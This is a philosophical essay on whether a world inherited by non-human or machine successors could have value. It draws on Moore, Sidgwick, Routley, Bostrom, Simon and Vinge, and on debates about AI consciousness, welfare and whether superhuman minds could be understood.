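One person might fear domination by AI because she expects to be alive when it happens, yet be content for kind machines to inherit the Earth after the last human had died peacefully. Another might want AI under strict control and think that a world without humans would have no value, whatever happened in it. Both would probably tell Verasight that they were concerned. To tell them apart, a survey would have to describe futures in which nobody dies early and music and mathematics continue, changing only who is there to enjoy them.

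## A future that no one experiences

The non-human heirs considered so far were all assumed to be conscious. If they are not, there may be nobody to inherit anything. In the version of the Visingsö story in which a comet kills every person in 1900, the oaks still stand in 1975. If the comet had killed the animals too, it would still be true that people planted the oaks, but it is unclear whether a standing wood would be any better than a burnt one. If it would not, nobody could have had a reason to plant oaks for a year in which nothing is conscious.

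### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a world without minds could contain nothing worth aiming at. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that, on reflection, none of the lasting results people call good is good apart from human existence, or at least apart from some consciousness or feeling. Although people call landscapes beautiful, he believed nobody would think it rational to produce natural beauty that no one could ever contemplate. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds.

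Sidgwick thought that people who saw the alternatives clearly would agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence. He held this view even though he knew that an artist can devote his life to beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, and that a scholar can care more about the growth of knowledge than about who possesses it. He set aside our influence on other intelligences because nobody could yet discuss it scientifically, so he gave no argument against working for conscious non-human heirs.

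G. E. Moore quoted this passage at length in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replied that he did consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody would see. He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, "one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world, or could. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He added that if nothing better were attainable, we would have a "positive duty" to make the world more beautiful.

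The comparison proves less than Moore wanted. Someone can prefer the beautiful world because filth is bad, while thinking that unseen beauty is neither good nor bad. Moore also excluded only human beings, whereas Sidgwick's claim was about consciousness of any kind, so a reader who imagines birds in Moore's forests can prefer the beautiful world without disagreeing with Sidgwick. Elsewhere in the book, Moore proposed a stricter test of whether we would judge a thing good if it existed entirely alone. This deals with the first problem, but it is harder to feel sure that a lone mountain range is good than that it is better than a rubbish heap.

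Moore became less sure of his view. *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) collects his later remarks. Further on in *Principia Ethica*, Moore called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. In his *Ethics* of 1912, he wrote that nothing seemed to be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience, which concedes Sidgwick's main point. His change of mind is some evidence against the earlier view, because his case for the two worlds rested on what seemed right to him when he thought about them. It does not refute that view, however, and the remarks Lamb quotes contain little argument.

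### The last man

In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Richard Routley described the last man to survive the collapse of the world system. Before he dies, the man painlessly kills every animal and plant he can. Routley was arguing against a principle he found at the heart of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The principle implies that the last man does nothing wrong. Routley thought the man plainly does wrong, and concluded that the principle is false.

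As Lamb points out, this early version of the argument does not require plants or animals to have final value. It requires only that the man acts wrongly, which could be explained in other ways. He may be killing things for no particular reason, in which case we could be condemning his character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* mentions Kant's suggestion that cruelty to a dog is bad because of the character it encourages. Kant worried about how such a person would go on to treat other people, and the last man has no other people to mistreat. But wanton destruction can still be a vice in someone who can no longer harm others.

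Routley's second example makes this explanation less convincing. In it, a large population knows that radiation has ended human reproduction. They humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, and replace the forests with plantations and quarries. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep everyone employed so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought they still behaved badly. J. Baird Callicott, an American environmental philosopher who introduced the example to a wider audience in 1979, said the last people acted out of bitterness. Lamb objects that adding this motive spoils the example, because innocent motives let us weigh the value of the forests and animals themselves against their usefulness to the people who destroy them.

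Both examples are also flawed as tests of whether an unexperienced future matters, because the victims include animals. On most views a deer has experiences, so killing the last deer prevents later experiences that might have been good. A purer test would be burning the last forest on a planet with no animals left. In 1974 Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, proposed a similar case about works of art. He supposed that all persons were doomed to die next Christmas Day, and thought it plausible that anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same moment.

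Lamb doubts that many people share Benn's reaction. Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what anyone could say to those who don't. He noted that a survey would show how people tend to answer, but not which answer is right. He also claimed that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values".

Even if Benn and Routley are right that it would be wrong to burn the forest or slash the paintings, it does not follow that anybody has a reason to plant a forest or paint a picture for a world without minds. A guest has a reason not to smash her host's vase, but that does not give her a reason to make another. Under Cohen's conservatism about existing valuable things, the last man would likewise be wrong to destroy them, but nobody would be required to create more.

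A counterpart to the last man could test whether there is a reason to build. This last woman could spend her final week burying acorns that will sprout after her death, on an Earth where nothing else will ever feel or see anything. Few people would blame her for reading a novel instead, but burying the acorns would not obviously be a waste of her time. Moore's early view implies that she would have a real reason to do it, because she is in the situation he described, where nothing better is attainable. The people who planted Visingsö in the 1830s were not in that situation, and neither is anyone alive today.

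### The imagined spectator

The way readers imagine these worlds is a more general reason to distrust all these verdicts. Moore told his readers to fill the beautiful world with whatever they most admired, and the ugly one with whatever most disgusted them. A reader who does this will picture, say, a sunset as it would look to someone standing there. She is then supposed to remove the onlooker and judge what is left, but she has already enjoyed the view, so her verdict may be about seeing the beautiful world rather than about the world itself. The same could be true of someone who pictures the last man's blackened forests.

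Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, an essay of 1979 that Richard wrote with Val Routley, supply the materials for a reply. They were answering a related argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Values depend on how valuers rank things.
2. Valuers rank things according to their own interests.
3. The valuers are human beings, or at least persons.
4. Therefore values depend on the interests of human beings or persons.

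The Routleys accept a version of the opening premise but reject the claim that valuers rank things according to their own interests. They argue that this claim rests on the same mistake as the argument that everyone is selfish because everyone does what he prefers. A person's preferences are his own, but they need not be about his own advantage. For example, someone may work to save a wilderness he never expects to see. A critic can insist that he does it for the satisfaction of knowing the wilderness is there. The Routleys answer that this stretches the word "interest" so far that the argument shows only that people value what they value.

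In the case of Moore's worlds, their point is that someone must make the judgement, but that person need not be in the world being judged. Anyone who pictures an uninhabited island pictures it from some viewpoint, but the island is still uninhabited. Similarly, people alive now can value a wood that will outlast every mind. Mannison is right that nobody in a world without valuers would value anything, but things in that world could still be worth valuing. Routley and Routley add that a thing can be valuable for its own sake even if its value depends on some valuing experience, so this position does not require values to exist apart from anyone who could recognise them.

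This answers the charge that it is incoherent to value what nobody experiences, but it does not show that Moore's verdict is free of the pleasure of imagining sunsets. One way to check is to imagine that both worlds are completely dark, that none of our senses could detect anything in them, and that we know only that one has an elegant mathematical order and the other has none. Someone who still thinks it better for the orderly world to exist is probably not just responding to the pleasure of picturing it. Many people's preference would probably weaken, and that would be a sign that much of it came from that pleasure.

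### A Disneyland with no children

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society far more advanced than ours, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no being who is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance. He called it "a Disneyland with no children" and thought it would be, in a sense, uninhabited, because nobody would be there to benefit from its economic miracles.

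The image makes the verdict look easier than it is. A theme park exists for its visitors, so without them it has failed. A glacier does not exist for anyone, and Moore's unseen mountains are more like the glacier. People who disagree about Bostrom's society may be making any of three claims:

- It has no value.
- It has some value, but none that could give our projects a point.
- It has value that could give our projects a point.

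Moore's 1942 statement implies that the society has no value. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) comes close to the same view. It recommends building machines to which no theory of consciousness could apply. The "ultimate value" of consciousness would then belong to humans alone, and machines could assist and protect it but never possess it. The proposal is meant for a world that still has people in it, and it leaves out animals, which presumably have some of this value too. But it has the uncomfortable consequence that if the machines outlasted every conscious being, they would have nothing of ultimate value left to protect.

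Other recent work supports this verdict less than it may appear to. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) holds that an AI without consciousness would plausibly lack moral standing, meaning we would not have to consider it for its own sake. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that being a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly for it, just is being conscious, or at least having the capacity for consciousness. Lee notes that it is odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. Even if an unconscious machine had desires and satisfied them, it might be no better off. Lee compares this to an object that has mass but no weight because no gravity acts on it.

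On Lee's view, Bostrom's society could satisfy billions of desires every second without benefiting anyone. A cathedral has no moral standing or welfare either, but few people conclude that it is worthless. To conclude from these views that the society has no value, one must also assume that nothing is good unless it is good for somebody. Sidgwick accepted something close to this, but Lee's thesis does not require it.

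It is harder to find anyone who defends the middle position, that the society has value but gives our projects no point, though two philosophers come close. Moore wrote in 1903 that in any actual choice we must put some greater, equally attainable good ahead of beauty for its own sake, so even then he thought unseen beauty would hardly ever decide what people should do. Scheffler denies that a thing's intrinsic value is by itself a reason to create more of it. Someone who combined this with Moore's early judgement could admire the machine society and see no reason to help build it. This seems the most reasonable view of a society whose only merits were intricacy and beauty, because anyone able to work for it could work for conscious beings instead.

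One defence of the claim that such a world could give our projects a point comes from Moore, who in 1903 believed we had a duty to create beauty when nothing better was possible. His view would help only projects that aim for something to exist. A sculptor who only wants her statue to stand could count the machine society as a success if it preserved the statue, but a doctor who wants people to suffer less could not, because nobody in that society can suffer.

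The other kind of defender thinks that unconscious machines could have interests of their own. Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* discusses a 2025 paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who think current language models seem to lack consciousness but have wellbeing on two standard theories. One theory identifies wellbeing with satisfied desires, and the other with a list of goods such as knowledge. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues more cautiously that, on some theories of desire, agency or excellence, it is plausible enough that an imagined AI called Antony would deserve moral consideration without consciousness, and that no one can conclusively rule out all of these theories. *Artificial Persons* (2026) confines its argument to systems stipulated to have no experience, and cites several recent authors who take similar positions, including Ladak, who concludes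 that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing.

If any of these authors is right, a machine civilisation could lack consciousness and still contain beings whose welfare matters morally. It would then differ from the society Bostrom described, in which he stipulated that nobody's welfare has moral significance, and benevolence would give people a reason to work for it. Kammerer, in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, goes further and argues that consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience, is probably morally insignificant. If so, it would matter little whether the machines were conscious, but it would also be harder to explain why pain is so bad, since most people think it is bad because of how it feels.

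Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, tests these views with a choice between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of "zombies", beings who resemble humans as closely as possible but experience nothing. He is inclined to think that only conscious beings matter for their own sake, because things are meaningful only to them, and that consciousness is therefore what makes them "loci of value". He would still kill the chicken, because he is not certain that zombies don't matter. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. With eight billion zombies, the same chance would make the expected loss equal to eight million chickens.

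But this is a choice about whom to kill, so it has the same difficulty as the last man thought experiment. Uncertainty about consciousness is a good reason to spare a civilisation that already exists, but a much weaker reason to create one, because people could use the same resources for beings whose consciousness is less in doubt. Chalmers also imagines conscious beings who think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion, and judges that killing one would be about as bad as killing a human. If he is right, a future can contain a great deal of value without anyone enjoying it, provided that someone is conscious.

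People who build machines may not be able to tell whether the machines will be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* treats that question as intractable and suggests an easier one, whether a machine has states that would be pleasant or unpleasant experiences *if* it were conscious. The suggestion is meant for treating present and near-future systems responsibly, but it could also guide someone working toward a world that machines inherit. She could try to ensure that if the machines feel anything, their lives are good. If they turned out to feel nothing, she would not have harmed them, but unless unconscious machines can have welfare, she would not have benefited them either.

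## Whether a history can pass from humans to something else

Suppose the heirs are conscious and live well, but are not human. Someone could still refuse to work for their world on the grounds that it would not continue our history. People who give money to a university or a political party often see themselves as joining something that began before them and will outlast them. If all such projects end with the last human, a good world afterwards would no more continue our efforts than a happy civilisation in another galaxy would.

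### Experience and expectation

The last essay in Koselleck's *Futures Past* discusses two concepts that help make this objection more exact, the *space of experience* and the *horizon of expectation*. The online reference work Philopedia explains the space of experience as the memories, traditions and earlier events that people can draw on to interpret the present. The horizon of expectation is the range of futures they anticipate, which also affects how they act now.

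When the Swedish crown planted its oaks, its space of experience included a long history of wooden warships, and its horizon of expectation included a navy that would still build its ships from timber.

On this account, a historical future exists only for the people who expect it, because expecting is something people do in the present and a horizon belongs to whoever is looking. The crown never expected the hikers who came to Visingsö, so they were never part of its historical future. If everyone who expects a certain future dies, that historical future no longer exists, even if the expected events still happen.

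Whether a world of machines belongs to our historical future depends partly on whether people alive now can connect it with what they remember and hope for. Whether the machines would count our past as part of their own experience is a separate question, and the two answers can differ. For example, Cicero never expected the Italian language, but Italian schoolchildren who read him are learning about their own past.

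According to the *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, a later collection of Koselleck's essays, he wanted abstract categories for the conditions under which human histories arise, not a philosophy of history based on supposed knowledge of how they end. He had humans in mind, but any being that remembers and anticipates could have experience and expectation in his sense, so the two concepts alone do not imply that a history must end when humans do.

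### The missing subject

An argument for that conclusion comes from the co-author of *Historical Futures*. Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A historical narrative needs a central subject, which holds it together and stays recognisable through every change.
2. Between about 1750 and 1850, Western thinkers came to see history as one great process, and they made humanity its subject.
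3. The prospect of posthumanity is the prospect of a new subject, more capable than humans, that takes humanity's place.
4. No single subject would then last from the human era into the posthuman one, so no coherent narrative could include both.
5. Therefore "posthumanity is not humanity's future", and humanity is not posthumanity's past.

The first step is somewhat plausible. Simon explains in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* (2018) that readers of a history of X must be able to identify X as X at every stage. A history of France can follow the country through revolutions and border changes because the country is still recognisably France.

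For the second step, Simon reviews the classic philosophies of history. Condorcet thought human faculties could keep improving for as long as the Earth lasts. Kant thought reason could develop fully only in the species, never in one person. In Hegel's account, the peoples of the ancient East knew only that one person was free, the Greeks and Romans knew that some were, and the Christian Germanic nations came to know that all human beings are. These writers disagreed about what was developing, but they all described a single subject, humanity, realising a potential it already had.

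Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, would dispute the third step. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist philosopher, traces the movement back to Enlightenment humanism, which would make posthumans the next stage of the same history. Simon replies by comparing two definitions from Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ*. In one, the aim is "fundamentally improving the human condition", and in the other, it is to "overcome fundamental human limitations". He thinks the second is closer to what transhumanists want, which is something better than a human being rather than a better human being. He mentions the philosopher David Roden, who also describes the relation between humans and posthumans as a disconnection.

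Simon makes two concessions that limit his argument. He says that posthumanity would not end history in the sense of change over time, but would bring more radical change than Western historians ever imagined. He also admits that it is debatable whether a historical narrative must have a central subject, and claims only that it typically needs one. That claim is too weak to support the fourth step, that *no* coherent narrative could cover both eras. If a few coherent histories lack a central subject, a history that runs from humans to machines might be one of them.

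Simon also cites the historian Hayden White for the view that coherence belongs to narratives, not to real events. If White is right, the fourth step describes a limit on storytelling and does not show any break in the events.

The second step raises a problem for the conclusion, because if eighteenth-century writers *made* humanity the subject of history, later writers can presumably choose a different one. Humanity was never an obvious unit. Kant and Hegel treated its unity as something still to be achieved, and feminist and postcolonial critics have since objected that the "humanity" in these stories was modelled on Western men. Writers who treated peoples who had never heard of one another as a single subject were already using a loose standard for what counts as the same subject. Bostrom offers an even larger subject. As Simon notes, he defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating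 intelligent life", which includes both humans and posthumans.

Simon knows that people can tell a continuous story of this kind. The biologist Julian Huxley told one in the 1950s, when he wrote that man had in effect become managing director of the business of evolution. Simon calls this way of thinking legitimate, safe and easy, but says we should avoid it because it makes something new look familiar. In *History Begins in the Future*, Simon (2018) illustrates the danger with some historians' response to climate change, which was to debate whether humans began to alter the planet 250 years ago, with the steam engine, or 11,000 years ago, with the rise of hunting civilisations. He points out that dating the new epoch back 11,000 years is hardly an adequate response to a call for urgent action.

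This complaint about complacency is fair, but having an ancestry does not make a thing harmless. Historians can trace the hydrogen bomb back through decades of physics and still find it just as alarming. The complaint also supports only the claim that we should not tell a continuous story, which is much weaker than the claim the argument depends on, that there is no such story to tell.

Simon proposes replacing the old idea of history with a "disrupted singular", a series in which new subjects come into existence one after another, each superseding the last. Humans and posthumans would then belong to the same history, although it would not be a history of anything developing. It is hard to see what would make this series *one* history, except that its members come one after another. He also says that each new subject has "no origin and no past condition" to develop from, which is hard to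 reconcile with machines that learn from human writing. He answers that he is describing how people perceive the change, not the change itself. His description then depends on what people are used to, and machines trained on human texts seem less disconnected from the human past than they did in 2018.

### How Latin became Italian

The history of languages is a good test of the argument, because scholars follow languages over very long periods without finding anything that stays the same throughout. Cicero could not hold a conversation with a Roman of today, because the nouns have lost their case endings, the sounds have shifted and much of the vocabulary is new. But at no point was a whole generation of parents unable to understand their children. Each stage grew out of the last, and a linguist can write a coherent history of the whole process even though neither Latin nor Italian is its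 subject from beginning to end.

A defender of the argument could say that the real subject of the history of Italian is the chain of speakers, or the everyday speech of the Italian peninsula. But if a chain counts as a subject whenever each link grows out of the previous one, then a chain that begins with humans and ends with machines could count too. If a subject has to stay the same in a stricter sense, then the history of Italian is not a proper history, which nobody believes. In either case, the fourth step does not follow from the first. The argument works only against histories in which a single thing develops a potential it had from the start, as humanity does in Kant and Hegel. That still matters, because a lot of talk about human destiny has this form.

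Whether machine heirs would resemble Italian depends on how they came to inherit the world. Suppose that humans and machines lived and worked together for several centuries. Machines would learn from people who could answer and correct them, and later machines would learn from both. A court might go on deciding cases throughout this time and never replace more than one judge at once. If each new judge could explain its reasoning to the colleagues it joined, nobody could name the day on which the court stopped being a human institution. The law at the end might baffle us as much as Italian would have baffled Cicero, but a historian could follow it all the way there. (Altered descendants would pass this test more easily, and they would satisfy Scheffler's requirement of a causal chain of births as well.)

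In his 2019 book, *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, Simon describes machines that would arrive quite differently, through a sudden event after which people lose control of what they have made and can no longer predict what will happen. Vinge thought the old rules might disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye". If each system designed a better one, the machines in charge a month later might share no aims or institutions with the people who built the first. Humans would have had no time to live alongside the systems in between. Intelligent species that evolved millions of years later would have even less of a link to humans.

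Machines trained on human books may fall somewhere between these cases, and ancient Mesopotamia is a closer parallel than Italy. Early in the second millennium BC, Akkadian finished replacing Sumerian as the spoken language of the south. Unlike Italian, which grew out of Latin, Akkadian was unrelated to the language it replaced. But Akkadian-speaking scribes had adopted the Sumerian script, and they kept studying and copying Sumerian texts for well over a thousand years after people stopped speaking the language at home. Scholars write about Mesopotamian literature as one tradition. A machine civilisation that kept reading human texts would continue our history in this weaker sense, but one that learned from them for its first few weeks and then discarded them probably would not.

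A fast change can be gradual for the machines that succeed us and abrupt for us. A thousand generations of machines might succeed one another in a year, each understanding the one before. A machine historian could then trace an unbroken path from human writing to its own time, although human observers saw only a rupture. Humanity would belong to the machines' space of experience even though the machines had never been within humanity's horizon of expectation. Simon presents the separation of our future from the machines and the separation of their past from us as if they came together, but in this case only the first would hold.

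### A story with no human hero

If small steps are enough for continuity, continuity is easy to find and may not be worth much. An example is Lyotard's story about the death of the Sun, which Brassier uses to argue that thought is already perishable. Lyotard was an unlikely person to tell a story about the whole of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018), in the 1960s he lost faith in Marxism's claim to have a single key to history, and in 1979 he defined the postmodern as disbelief in "metanarratives", the large stories modern thinkers had used to justify science and politics.

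In the story, as Woodward retells it, energy tends to become disorganised. Against the odds, some of it forms organised systems, and those that can take in energy from outside last longer. More complex systems are better at this. On Earth the process leads from living cells to sexual reproduction and then to human beings, whose language lets them examine their own methods and improve them. Farming and industry give them new sources of energy. Liberal democracies eventually win out over rigid societies because they are more flexible and so exploit energy more efficiently. After that, the only serious threat is the end of the Sun, and all research, from astrophysics to sports technology, turns out to be preparation for leaving Earth.

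*A Postmodern Fable*, the longest version, opens with the question of what "the Brain and its Human" will look like when they leave (quoted in *Lyotard’s Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*). The phrase makes the human an accessory of the brain.

On Woodward's reading, the hero of the story is organised complexity, and human beings are only its most advanced carriers so far. Its escape gives humans nothing to hope for, because they have to give way to whatever comes next. Lyotard presents the story as a fantasy of "the system", his term for modern technology and capitalism together, and does not endorse it. In one version he makes the system the narrator. He wanted to state the outlook he opposed in its strongest form so that he could resist it properly. If only efficient use of energy matters, it makes sense to get rid of whatever performs badly, and he suggested that this might include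 the entire Third World. In his last line he asks readers to reflect on the fable rather than believe it.

The fable provides what the argument about posthumanity lacked, a single subject that lasts from the human era into the next one. But it gives people very little to work for, because a history can continue without including anything that the people in it cared about. Someone who has spent her life on childhood leukaemia or a village choir has no more reason to welcome her successors after learning that they too will be complex systems.

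Others tell similar stories in earnest. The architectural theorist Charles Jencks, whom Woodward discusses, believes that the growth of complexity in the universe could give human activity a direction and "orient a global civilization". Faggella's picture of life as a flame is another such story. The philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson objects that these stories read human purposes into nature, and calls them "as anthropomorphic as hell". The people who tell them take a long series of accidents, pick out the qualities they admire in themselves, and describe everything earlier as leading up to those qualities.

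He supports the charge with some science, which Woodward summarises. Natural selection does not favour complexity as such, and in many environments simple organisms survive better than complex ones. If the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs had missed the Earth, human life would likely never have evolved in its present form. The chemist Ilya Prigogine found that processes which increase disorder can also help complex systems to form.

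Ansell Pearson directs the same criticism at Lyotard, whom he accuses of giving capitalism a life and a goal of its own. Woodward replies that this takes the fable too literally, and he is surely right, given who tells it. Woodward also warns that enthusiasts can answer scientific criticism by updating their science. They may be able to, but that would not answer the main objection. Even if complexity had increased without interruption for four billion years, this would be a trend and not a purpose, and someone would still have to explain why more complexity would be good.

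The objection does not apply to ordinary continuity. A linguist can trace Latin into Italian without supposing that Latin was meant to become Italian. A historian could likewise trace human institutions into machine ones without suggesting that humans existed for the sake of machines.

### Working for a history that is not one's own

So some machine heirs would continue our history and others would not. The remaining question is whether the point of an act done now could lie in a world whose machine heirs do not continue our history.

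Simon thinks people can still act on prospects they cannot fit into a story. Nineteenth-century nationalists and socialists acted to bring about the future their histories promised, whereas people who negotiate nuclear treaties or demand safety checks on new technology are trying to avert the worst future. This describes much recent politics well, but it does not settle whether a history can pass from humans to something else. Someone who tries to prevent a posthuman takeover does so to keep human history going, and her reasons come from inside that history.

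Earlier societies provide better evidence. Simon quotes Koselleck as saying that before the Enlightenment the Christian worldview had no history "for which humanity might have been the subject". He also discusses the Indian scholar Ashis Nandy, who argues that many societies had meaningful ways of relating to the past and the future that were not historical at all. People in such societies dug wells and planted orchards that would outlast them. Their work evidently had a point, which cannot have depended on a belief that they belonged to the history of humanity. Many of them no doubt relied on the continuity of something smaller, such as a family, a village or a church, but a person who digs a well beside a road knows that it will be useful to travellers who belong to none of these.

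Some aims do require the agent's own history to continue. The French historian Jules Michelet was proud of having helped to create the French nation, and he could hardly have considered a future without France a success, however happy its inhabitants. Other aims don't depend on that history, and many depend on it only in part. Suppose that a Swedish forester planted oaks in Pomerania in 1790. Within thirty years the land belonged to Prussia, and his trees were no longer part of Swedish history. If he had planted them only for the Swedish navy, his work had failed, but if he had also wanted the local people to have timber and shade, that part of his aim survived.

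The same distinction applies to a world of heirs who owe us nothing, though that world would be much stranger than Pomerania under the Prussians. Someone who wants the human story to go on has no reason to work for newcomers who will never hear of it, but someone who wants less pain in the world does, if the newcomers can feel pain and something she does now will affect it.

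## What it means for a mind to be beyond human comprehension

Even the newcomers who owe us nothing had thoughts and aims that a patient human could follow. Opaque minds do not. But someone who says that a mind is beyond understanding may mean any of four things:

1. We cannot predict what it will do.
2. Its reasoning is too long for us to follow.
3. It uses concepts that we cannot acquire.
4. Its aims would not strike us as worth having, even after a full explanation.

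Unpredictable behavior, reasoning too long to follow, concepts we cannot learn, and aims we cannot share are different barriers to understanding a mind, and none implies the next. Nobody can predict a man who settles every choice by rolling a die, but his reasoning is short and simple. Reasoning can also be too long to follow when every concept in it is familiar. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of them the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force mate. A beginner can see that each move is legal, but no grandmaster can explain why most of them are necessary. Some machine proofs in mathematics raise the same difficulty. And a person who will never be able to learn immunology can still share her doctor's aim in vaccinating her, which is to keep her from falling ill.

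We can also fail to see the appeal of a mind's aims when we understand everything else about it. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. We could predict his behavior and follow his reasoning, and we already have all his concepts, but most of us would still see no point in what he does. His mind is not opaque to us, so a future that belonged to beings like him might disappoint us without being mysterious.

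### Vinge's wall across the future

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) makes the best-known claim that people could not foresee the future once superhuman minds exist. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought that at that point "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because they felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on how to reason about agents smarter than oneself, quotes his account of submitting a story about such an intelligence to the editor John Campbell, who replied that Vinge could not write it and neither could anyone else.

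A simple argument supports part of this claim. If you could predict every move of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers played worse than it did, so they could not have foreseen all its moves. The argument is sound, but it applies only to predicting exact actions.

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, which is human thought sped up, from strong superhumanity, which is thought of a different quality. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in one day. We could never keep up with it, though we might understand any page of its notes. To illustrate strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. If superhuman minds are to us as we are to dogs, they will have concepts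 we cannot acquire. He also thought the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame suits separate minds that exchange information slowly, whereas superhuman minds could copy and merge parts of themselves.

The essay moves from prediction to concepts and then to values, but an argument that we cannot predict a mind does not support claims about its concepts or values. Vinge also says a good deal about what lies beyond his wall. He thinks some notions of ethics would still apply there, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed his claim on a mailing list, he restated it more cautiously, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This version is easier to believe, and it leaves open how much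 we would still understand.

### What a chess spectator can know

A weak chess player watching a strong one can have almost no idea what the next move will be and still predict the result with confidence. The expected result can be calculated from the players' Elo ratings alone. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than her opponent's, her expected score in a game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a difference of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so her expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99 points in a hundred games.

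Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* describes a chess spectator so weak that he would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position, because all he can do is pick the move that looks best to him. He still expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster, and this expectation could turn out to be wrong, so he knows something about Kasparov.

Arbital adds a test showing that such knowledge of the result does not come from knowing the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random one. An unlikely move would also worry you more from Deep Blue, which has probably found something you missed, than from the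 random program, which has probably just blundered.

This refutes the claim that we can know nothing about minds cleverer than our own, but it works only because the spectator knows what winning is. According to the essay on Kasparov, the result is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". The essay also gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict a single turn, but you are confident that you will arrive because you know where your friend is trying to go.

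Suppose instead that you watch two strangers move chess pieces by rules you don't know, and you are told that one of them is rated 800 points higher than the other. You can still expect her to score about 0.99, but because you don't know what she is trying to achieve, you can't predict what the board will look like when she wins. In some variants of chess, the first player to lose all her pieces wins, so a position that looks lost may be winning. If you thought she was equally likely to have any one of ten incompatible aims, you could be only about 10% confident that the game would end in any particular one of the ten ways.

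There are two ways to recover part of the forecast. Arbital points out that we may know an agent's methods better than its goals. People who found a giant alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. They might also infer a goal from what the machine's past actions had in common, but we have no record of actions for minds that do not yet exist. Knowing their methods would tell us that our heirs will gather energy, which they might do whether they meant to run hospitals or torture chambers.

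Hal Finney made the other suggestion in the 1998 discussion. People often say that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, and conclude that we could not understand them at all. Finney replied that insects predict us rather well in the few respects that concern them. Butterflies instinctively avoid large animals, which serves them well around people, and fleas, lice and cockroaches have long lived off humans. We might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that matter most to us, with no idea of the rest. But such predictions can fail, since nothing in the behaviour of fleas prepared them for insecticide, which people invented for reasons no flea could represent.

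### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

If nobody could ever interpret a mind, there may be no reason to call it a mind. Davidson (1974) raised this doubt about language in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, where he argued against the view that two groups of people can have systems of concepts so different that neither could translate what the other says.

He began with a short argument, that any evidence that we could not interpret a creature's noises as speech is equally evidence that they are not speech. He thought the conclusion true but the argument unsatisfactory, since it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. His longer argument runs roughly as follows:

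1. Speech requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright has to present himself as believing exactly that.
2. We can hardly attribute such exact beliefs to a speaker unless we can translate her words.
3. A language that we could never translate would therefore need some other claim to be one. The best candidate is that its sentences are largely true, although we cannot translate them.
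4. But we do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to state when each of its sentences is true. An English speaker meets this requirement for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and in doing so she has translated it.
5. So we have no usable test for a language that is largely true and untranslatable.

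Davidson thought that we can make sense of a failure to translate part of a language if the failure is local enough, because we can locate it by translating the rest. If your companion points at a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl, he may have made a mistake, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can ask which it is only because you agree with him about so much else. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* traces part of Davidson's position to radical interpretation, in which an interpreter has to make sense of a speaker from scratch. She needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa, so she has to assume that he is right about most things. Davidson concluded that an interpreter could never have grounds for saying that someone else's concepts or beliefs were utterly unlike hers.

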